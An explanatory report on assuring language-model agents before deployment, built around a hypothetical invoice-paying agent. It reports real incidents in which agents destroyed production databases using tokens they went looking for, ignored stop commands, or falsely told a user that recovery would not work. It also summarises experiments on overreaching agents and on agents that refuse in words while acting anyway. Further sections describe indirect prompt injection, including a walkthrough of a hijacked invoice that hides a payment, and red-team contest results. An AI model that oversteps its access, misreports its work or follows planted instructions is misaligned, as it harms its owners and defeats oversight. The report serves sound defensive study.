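# Safety, security and controllability of language-model agents before deployment

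## What a language-model agent is and what must be assured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Companies use such agents to write and run code, search records, answer email and make payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, but each does one job, whereas a language model can attempt almost any task someone can describe. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that humans oversee the agent far less often than it acts. Assuring an agent therefore means finding good grounds, before anyone relies on it, for trusting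 what it will do without supervision.

### How the loop works

A hypothetical agent that handles invoices for a mid-sized company illustrates the parts of a language-model agent. It reads suppliers' emails, looks up orders and past payments, pays bills of up to €1,000 by itself, and asks the finance manager to approve anything larger. If a supplier emails a bill for €640, the agent can pay it without approval.

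1. The software around the model assembles the instructions: the company's standing orders, the supplier's email and a description of each tool the model may use.
2. The model reads all this and writes its output, part of which may be ordinary text, such as a remark that it will check the bill against the order.
3. The output may also contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here to look up the purchase order. The software checks that the agent has permission and runs the lookup.
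4. The database returns the order, and the software adds this result to the text that the model will read next.
5. The model runs again on the longer text and requests the next step, a payment of €640. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message with no tool call, or when the software reaches a limit on time or steps.

The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) adds the environment in which the agent acts and writes the whole system as S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment. At turn t, the harness builds an observation o_t from the environment's state s_t and the history so far. The model returns text and perhaps an action request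 a_t. If the harness permits the action, the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}. The model only writes text, and the harness carries out the actions that text requests, such as bank payments.

What the invoice agent could do wrong depends on its tools and on the credentials (logins and access tokens) that the harness holds for it.

| Tool | Credential | Can the company undo the action alone? |
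|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Mailbox login | Nothing to undo, but outsiders write what the agent reads |
| Look up suppliers, orders and past payments | Read-only database login | Nothing to undo |
| Record a payment in the ledger | Ledger login | Yes |
| Email a supplier | Mailbox login | No |
| Pay a given amount to a given account, up to €1,000 | Bank token | No |
| Pay a larger bill after the manager approves | Bank token and the approval | No |

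In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend judging an agent by the actions it can take rather than by its individual tools, because a single tool can permit many actions. Even this modest office helper has three of the capabilities they list: it makes business transactions, writes to outsiders in the company's name and handles company data.

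### Why agents differ from chatbots

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the external effect of a bare language model as "textual impact only" and that of an agent as direct manipulation of its environment. If a chatbot misreads €64.00 as €640, a clerk can catch the error, but the invoice agent sends the money.

It also records the payment, finds the record next month and treats €640 as the usual price. Errors carry across steps, and long tasks give them many chances to start. If each step went wrong independently with probability p, a task of n steps would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 63% for p = 1% and n = 100. Real steps are not independent, because agents build on their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined annotated agent failures on three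 benchmarks and estimated that agents had built on their own mistakes in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them, though judging which step was wrong involves some guesswork. Agents also do not reliably notice and repair their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through long tasks on two benchmarks. It found errors in 79% of runs on one and 96% on the other, and the model fully corrected them in only about 14% of the runs with errors. Stronger models may well do better.

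A subtler difference is that an agent produces both words and actions, and the two can disagree. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 harmful requests in simulated workplaces, with tools that could carry the requests out. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its closing text. Even when the instructions told the models to refuse improper requests, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which its text refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its runs with a text refusal. The scoring was strict, since in most of the workplaces any query to a sensitive database counted. Some models may have looked at the data first and refused afterwards, but looking at a confidential record is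 itself harmful.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined the same gap by giving five open models matched versions of each harmful request, one in plain chat and others with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Command R's low figure overstates its safety, because it called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests and did so unsafely every time. The prompts with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Even so, a chat test cannot replace a test of what the agent does.

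### The same model in different harnesses

Two versions of the invoice agent could use the same model but enforce the €1,000 limit differently. In the first, the limit is a sentence in the instructions, and the payment tool accepts any amount. In the second, the payment tool rejects any larger sum unless the manager's approval comes with it. If the model misreads a bill and requests €50,000, the company using the first version loses that money, while the second version rejects the payment and logs an error.

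Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 office-style cases for *HarnessRisk*. Each case pairs an ordinary assignment with a hostile instruction that an outsider has hidden in the material the agent reads, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. They ran every case three times in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and had another model judge the results. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the hidden instruction had its intended effect.

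| Model | OpenClaw harness | Hermes harness | Nanobot harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

GLM-5.2 finished the ordinary assignment in 93% to 97% of runs in all three harnesses, so a drop in usefulness does not explain why it was harder to hijack in some of them. No harness was best for every model. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2's output included an explicit warning about a security risk in 92% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in more than half, so the model's warnings and actions again did not match.

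The harness also matters when there is no attacker, though its effect is smaller. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models against banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewing step and 82.1% in a harness where it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. The results for another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, hardly changed. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell just short of the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.07), so the result is tentative, but it is a reason for caution about keeping the invoice agent's payment policy in a searchable folder.

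The model also matters. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared coding agents in the same harness, OpenAI's Codex, and found that Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol each passed 97.2% of the harmless versions of its tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39 percentage points. When Bisconti and colleagues moved GPT-5.3 into a Codex harness, it made unsafe changes in only 3.8% of cases, but it also did less of the harmless work, so the low figure may partly reflect inactivity. A test result therefore applies only to the model, harness and environment tested, and a company that changes any of these has, strictly, an untested agent.

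### Safety, security and controllability

Safety means that the agent does no serious harm when nobody is attacking it. Security means that it keeps to its owner's rules when somebody tries to subvert it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also distinguishes the two by intent, but notes that others do not. The International AI Safety Report, for example, counts malicious use under safety. Controllability means that authorised people can see, limit, correct and stop the agent in time. Under ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a controllable system must show its state to the person in control, and must accept and carry out that person's instructions.

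An agent can fail on safety alone. On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, let the coding agent Claude Code manage his cloud servers, and told the story as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers according to a file recording what exists. That file was on Grigorev's old computer, so the agent began building everything a second time. He noticed and stopped it. During the clean-up he supplied the old file, the agent put it in place of the current one, and it then ran a command that destroyed everything listed there, including the live database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about 24 hours later. No attacker was involved, and Grigorev was watching an agent that he had successfully interrupted earlier the same evening. He had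 read its announcement of the fatal command and found it reasonable. (Nobody tested the agent's security that night, so the case shows only that harm needs no breach.)

The banking assistant of the Dutch bank bunq is an example of missing security. According to Clauday's *A One-Cent Transfer Can Hijack a Banking Agent*, a second-hand summary, the security firm Blue41 found that anyone could send a customer one cent with a crafted message in the reference field. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the message and could follow it, for instance by presenting a fraudulent link. The summary mentions no problems in ordinary use, and the bank fixed the flaw before Blue41 published its findings. The invoice agent has the same weakness because its job is to read what strangers send.

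Controllability failed in another incident of February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, had told an agent running on OpenClaw to ask before acting on her inbox, but it started deleting emails without asking. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the instruction was lost when the harness condensed a long history to fit the model's input, and that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote (Fortune, 2026), and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The unwanted deletions were also a safety failure, but controllability can fail on its own. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in widely used agent frameworks, a pause for human approval can hold one action while another action from the same step goes ahead. An invoice agent could therefore judge every bill sensibly and resist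 every fraud attempt, yet still email a supplier that payment is coming before the manager refuses it.

### The stages before release

A developer trains a model, tests what it can do, uses it inside the company, offers it to selected customers and releases it to the public, though the order varies and the stages overlap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats release as a choice among strategies, such as gradual release, restricted access or access only through the developer's own servers.

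Agents act at each of these stages. Training now includes letting a model attempt tasks with tools and rewarding success, and capability tests may ask it to break into practice computers. Both normally happen in a sandbox, but its isolation depends on how it is configured, and a task that needs the web or a software download requires some outside access. In internal deployment, where the company that built a model uses it, the agent works on real systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by the "privileged tasks" they do, and lists machine-learning engineering and AI research among their uses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) places this internal use in the weeks or months before a possible public release and notes that internal versions may have greater capabilities, wider access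 or weaker safety filters than public ones. The least restricted version of a model can therefore be working on valuable systems well before its launch. The law may already cover some of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

"Before deployment" also means different dates to different companies. The firm that builds the invoice agent buys a model that its maker released months ago but never tested with this mailbox, bank token and approval rule. The firm has to go through its own stages. It might run the agent on last year's emails with a dummy bank, then on live email with the manager approving every payment, and only then let it pay small bills alone. Once the agent reads live email, anyone who knows the address can try to give it instructions.

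## Accidents in ordinary use, with no attacker

The best-documented accidents with language-model agents follow much the same pattern. An agent meets an obstacle in a routine task, such as a failed login, and makes a wrong assumption about how to get past it. It has or finds a credential that gives it far more access than the task requires. It then uses that credential to run a command that is hard or impossible to undo, without anyone having to confirm it. For example, if the ledger rejected its login, an ordinary payment script would stop with an error message. The invoice agent might instead find an administrator's password in an old email, mistake the live ledger for a test copy and reset it.

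### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system in which developers test changes. According to the founder's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without realising that it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's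 interface carried it out without asking for confirmation. This deleted the live database and the volume's backups in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

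Accounts of the case differ on the date and the damage. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts it on "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Crane wrote that Saturday about the previous afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives April 24. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post 30 hours is how long Railway had been unable to say whether it could recover the data. By then, customers were already working from the old backup. Railway did recover the data, after two days according to Computing, and Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's relieved post of April 27. The harm was therefore about two days without the latest records and a great deal of manual work, but no permanent loss.

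Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating such details with caution because they come partly from the chatbot. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action. The evidence for the token and the deletion request is firmer, because Railway confirmed both. One of the rules that the agent quoted against itself forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and does not mention databases.

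### What the model did and what others had allowed

Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) concedes that a program's request to delete a volume took effect at once, while anyone who deleted one through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. Crane had complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to a single workspace or project did exist, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced the broadest token. The narrower tokens limited how much of an account a program could reach, but Crane also wanted tokens limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, though Railway also held emergency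 copies at another site.

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent, which builds software from a conversation. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported that month. The agent then told him that restoring the earlier state would not work, but it did, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack treated the affair as mostly a social-media storm, because Replit had backups and Lemkin had simply believed the agent. That is fair about the lost data, but an owner who is wrongly told that recovery won't work may give up on it.

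Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata about the DataTalks.Club case, says the agent, Claude, had earlier advised him to keep his new website's servers separate from the course platform. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The later deletion also deleted the automatic backups, so recovery depended on a copy that Amazon held and he could not see.

| | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
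|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Searched for a token and deleted a volume unasked | Changed live data during a freeze, then gave false information about recovery | Replaced the current server record with an old one and destroyed everything on it |
| The tool maker | Cursor sent the request without human approval | Replit let an agent in development reach live data | Claude Code could run Terraform with automatic approval |
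| The cloud provider | Railway deleted at once, with no undo | Replit ran the platform too, and had working backups | Amazon deleted the database and its visible backups on request |
| The user | Kept a powerful token where the agent could read it | Relied on a written freeze | Mixed two projects and let the destroy command run |

### Permission failure or bad judgement?

One view is that these are ordinary permission failures. People deleted live databases by mistake long before language models existed, and a faulty script with the same token could have done the same damage. Computing reported that many users on X blamed PocketOS as much as its suppliers. Fortune (2026) traced the DataTalks.Club deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev blamed himself. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but he too wants the protection built into tokens and deletion interfaces, because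 a model may not follow written instructions. The remedy on this view is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

One can reply that a script would not have gone looking for the token. When the PocketOS agent met the mismatched credential, it could easily have stopped and reported the problem. Abdelwahab points out that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway has an interest in saying so, but Crane's account is consistent with this.

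Definitions from two benchmarks help separate the cases. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts harm as unintended if nobody explicitly asked for it, a careful and competent agent could have done the task without causing it, and it came from a misreading or from excessive use of delegated control. The PocketOS deletion fits this definition. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) is stricter because it excludes general mistakes, in which an agent understands what the user wants but makes an error while doing it. DataTalks.Club looks like such a mistake, because Grigorev had asked for deletions and the agent worked from the wrong list. PocketOS is harder to classify because the agent chose to delete a volume but, if its explanation is accurate, did not know that the volume was live.

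In practice the disagreement is about what to fix first. Better permissions would have limited the damage in all three cases, whatever the model did. They would not stop an agent from misusing access that its task requires, so the model's judgement still matters.

### Experiments with harmless requests

Experiments can vary the model and the harness separately, which accident reports cannot. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, wrote 500 harmless assignments, each of which an agent could finish without overstepping. In one, the user asks for a folder to be tidied. It contains two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the live system's passwords. A run counted as overeager if the agent changed anything, or read anything sensitive, that the request had not authorised. The researchers made about 7,500 runs, and these are the rates for the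 three models that they tried in every harness:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rate of overeager behavior with every model. The scoring used fixed rules that were somewhat too strict. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer agreed with 76% of the verdicts that an agent had been overeager.

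The wording of the request also mattered. In 76 paired assignments, deleting a passage that set out what the user consented to raised Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. An agent can therefore look safer in a test that spells out the limits than it will be with users who leave them out. The size of this effect is uncertain. For GLM-4.6, it was 17.1 percentage points in the paired assignments but 2.6 in the larger and more varied set.

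A follow-up paper, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 combinations of harness and model with 500 runs each. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. The harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the model for 21%, and particular pairings of the two for the rest. In one task, which closely resembles the PocketOS case, the user asked only for a database to be moved to a new layout, but four different agents copied the live system's password into a file.

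OpenHands had the lowest rate of overreach of any harness in the first study and the highest in the second. Its rate with Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.1% to 42.8%. Much of the increase probably comes from the method. *SNARE* also counts any unrequested addition or removal of a file, even one the user would have accepted. It adds pressure to the requests and spends part of its runs on kinds of scenario that have already produced failures. The paper says that its figures measure how often the method can elicit overreach, not how often overreach happens in normal work. A company could not use either study to predict how often its agent will overstep, and the reversal is a reason to distrust any ranking of harnesses based on one benchmark.

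Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, examined how agents go wrong over several turns. They gave seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1, tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and up to ten turns. Of the four tasks, one was harmless (calculate an average profit), one was malicious (delete a patient's record "just for fun"), and two were dilemmas, such as whether to move a child up a transplant-style waiting list by altering the data. The published rates come from a single run of each model on each task.

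They call it operational hallucination when an agent keeps acting in a way that does not fit the actual state of the task, and they measured it as three or more identical tool calls in a row. It occurred in one of the seven harmless runs, three of the seven malicious runs and five of the 14 dilemma runs. In one harmless run, the agent found the right answer early but kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. Such repetition wastes money when the action is a calculation and would be much worse if it were a payment.

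Safety drift means that an agent first refuses and then moves towards the forbidden action anyway. On the malicious task, six of the seven models refused in writing, but four of those six (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) still used their tools. The scoring was strict and counted any tool call as a failure. Because the task was malicious, the result bears only indirectly on accidents during honest work.

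Yu and colleagues then replayed the drifting runs through a simple automatic check on each proposed tool call. The check flagged the unsafe call in every run before any data changed, and raised no false alarm on the harmless task. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the published results show only four such runs and the check reused detection rules from the study's own scoring program, although the researchers say they identified the failures separately. They also never ran the check live, so the study doesn't show what the agents would have tried after a block. At PocketOS, a rule that held every volume deletion for approval would have caught the deletion, but a check for contradictions between refusals and actions might have found nothing, because Crane's account mentions no refusal.

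### The missing denominator

Reports of similar accidents have continued. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Not all the affected users are programmers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the deletion of a year of lecture notes.

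None of this gives an accident rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. If agents make N runs and k accidents become public, which is a fraction r of all accidents, the rate is k / (rN). The public record gives k, but r and N can only be guessed. For example, if 20 accidents are public and these are a tenth of the total, the rate would be one in 5,000 with a million runs and one in five million with a billion.

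The largest public collections do not fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that listed about 19,565 AI incidents and hazards of all kinds in early December 2026. It gathers them from news articles and shows them as a share of AI events in the news, which measures press attention rather than the use of agents. Its entries can also repeat outdated accounts. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev lost the data, although Amazon had restored it a week before. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* likewise still lists "significant data loss".

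The same gap makes comparisons unreliable. Claude models appear in most of the cases above, which could mean that they are more dangerous than their rivals or only that more people use them for this work. The record also cannot show whether agents delete more databases than human engineers would over the same amount of work, or how much each link in the usual chain adds to the risk, since nobody reports an agent that holds an overly powerful token and does nothing wrong with it. Single cases can still support narrower conclusions about cause. If Railway's 48-hour delay had applied to requests from programs in April 2026, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon.

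## How outsiders take control of an agent

The agents in the accidents above misread their situation on their own. An outsider can cause a similar mistake on purpose through indirect prompt injection, the method behind the one-cent transfer to bunq's customers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists sending out the user's private data and downloading malicious code among its examples of harm. In a direct prompt injection, by contrast, the person typing to the agent tries to override its rules.

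### One hijacked invoice

Suppose a fraudster targets the company whose invoice agent pays bills of up to €1,000 by itself.

1. The fraudster emails the company a plausible bill for €640. The attachment also contains a passage meant for the agent and not for human readers. It asks for a further €900 to go to another account, and for the agent's report to leave this out.
2. The harness fetches the email and adds it to the text that the model will read, after the company's standing orders.
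3. The model writes two payment requests instead of one.
4. The harness checks both. The bank token is valid and each sum is under the limit, so the harness makes both payments.
5. The model's closing message tells the finance manager that the agent has paid one bill of €640.

The fraudster needed only an email address that the company gives to every supplier. The harness worked as designed. The €1,000 limit does not stop the fraudster from sending another email tomorrow. The manager could find the missing €900 on the bank statement, but nothing in the report indicates a need to check.

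Researchers have found the same weakness in widely used products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an indirect injection to extract data without any action by the user.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms meant for names and addresses, and badly written programs ran them. The standard fix is to send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command.

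A language model has no such separation. The harness joins the company's instructions (I) and the supplier's email (D) into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the probability of each next token given all of it, P(next token | I, D). Anything in D can therefore change what the model writes, including its tool calls. The harness marks where each part came from, but the model reads the markers as tokens too. Developers train models to give more weight to the company's instructions than to an email. This training produces a strong tendency, but an unusual email may still overcome it.

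The agent cannot ignore D, because its job is to act on what suppliers write. Honest suppliers also make requests, such as to pay by the 30th or to quote a reference number, and the agent should follow many of them. To pick out the fraudster's passage, the model has to judge who is entitled to ask for what. A filter that screens emails before the model reads them has to make the same judgment. The later section on proof covers designs that keep untrusted text away from the decisions about which actions to take.

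### Poisoned tools, memory and messages

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers, describes several routes besides email. An agent learns what a tool does from a written description, so whoever supplies the tool can hide instructions in that description. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a document that an agent reads today can plant a note that affects an unrelated task weeks later. In a company that runs several agents, one hijacked agent can pass hostile instructions to others that trust its messages.

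Poisoned memory would be a particular problem for the invoice agent, because a false note that a supplier had changed banks could divert every later payment to that supplier, even though the later emails were all genuine. One attack that Chu cites, MINJA, planted false entries using only ordinary queries to the agent. Its 98.2% success rate measures how often entries got into memory, not how often they caused harm. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions, so the figures below are of little use for judging this kind of attack.

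### The 2025 competition

The largest early measurement came from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents break their stated rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 60,000 times, including repeatedly against every model.

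Participants could attack directly in conversation or indirectly through material that the agent read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an illicit purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the wide gap suggests that models had learned to resist malicious requests in conversation much better than malicious instructions in the material they read.

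The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. They counted the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked:

| Attack queries per scenario | Scenarios in which the agent broke a rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| 10 | Close to 100% for most models |
| 100 | Nearly all, for most models |

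These figures show what someone with a library of proven attacks could have done in 2025. A newly written attack would have failed much more often.

### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next large study covered only indirect injection and added the condition that the user should not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Agents used office and household tools in 18 of the scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with mouse and keyboard in eight.

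Each scenario began partway through an ordinary conversation. The participant controlled part of one email, file or web page, and the agent then had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant used a marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

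An attack normally had to pass two tests to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's closing message revealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the first test and two used only the second. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When four scenarios from a trial round are excluded, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

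Because of the second test, the headline rates are lower than the rates of hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its closing message passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's message passed in only about 24% of cases, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attentive user might have noticed the other hijackings, though perhaps only after the money was gone.

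More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on it, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more, since the Claude and GPT models all had comparatively low rates.

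#### How attacks transfer between models

After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success rates were much higher than in the contest because every attack had already worked at least once. They ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

Attacks mostly transferred from the harder models to the easier ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who beats the best-defended model can therefore expect to beat many others with the same text. Together, 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the models share some weakness in how they learn to follow instructions. The most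 successful general strategy used text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which fits the explanation above.

The replay also shows how much a single trial depends on luck. Attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had worked on before, although those on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time. During the contest, each attack had only one trial per model.

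#### What the rates leave out

Participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They saw the whole conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters some of them normally place around their models, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering. Reasoning may help a little, since the replayed attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without it and 30% with it. The researchers therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contest did not let attackers adapt to the agent's replies over several turns, which might work better.

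### Why the two sets of rates are not comparable

The 2025 and 2026 contests measured different things, so their results don't show whether agents became harder to attack. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026, which could suggest no improvement. Comparing the 27.1% success rate for indirect attacks in 2025 with the 8.5% for the weakest model in 2026 could suggest great progress.

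| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13, mostly newer |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect, over one or more turns | Indirect, in a single turn |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated rule | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, its closing message gave no sign of it |
| Published rates are a share of | User sessions | Attempts |

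Whether success is counted per session or per attempt (the last row) makes a large difference by itself. In the 2025 contest, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts. Requiring secrecy matters about as much for some models, since it roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate in 2026.

Running the same attacks against an older and a newer model is a fairer test of progress. In the 2026 replay, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This difference somewhat overstates the improvement, because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none were chosen for having beaten Gemini 3 Pro.

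### Results for newer models

The developers' own figures are more recent and appear mainly in system cards, the documents in which a company describes its tests of a new model. VentureBeat reported the figures Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5 in June. For OpenAI's models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 3 update, and Cross gives the October figures for GPT-6 Sol.

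| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
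| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test environments | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 2.87% |

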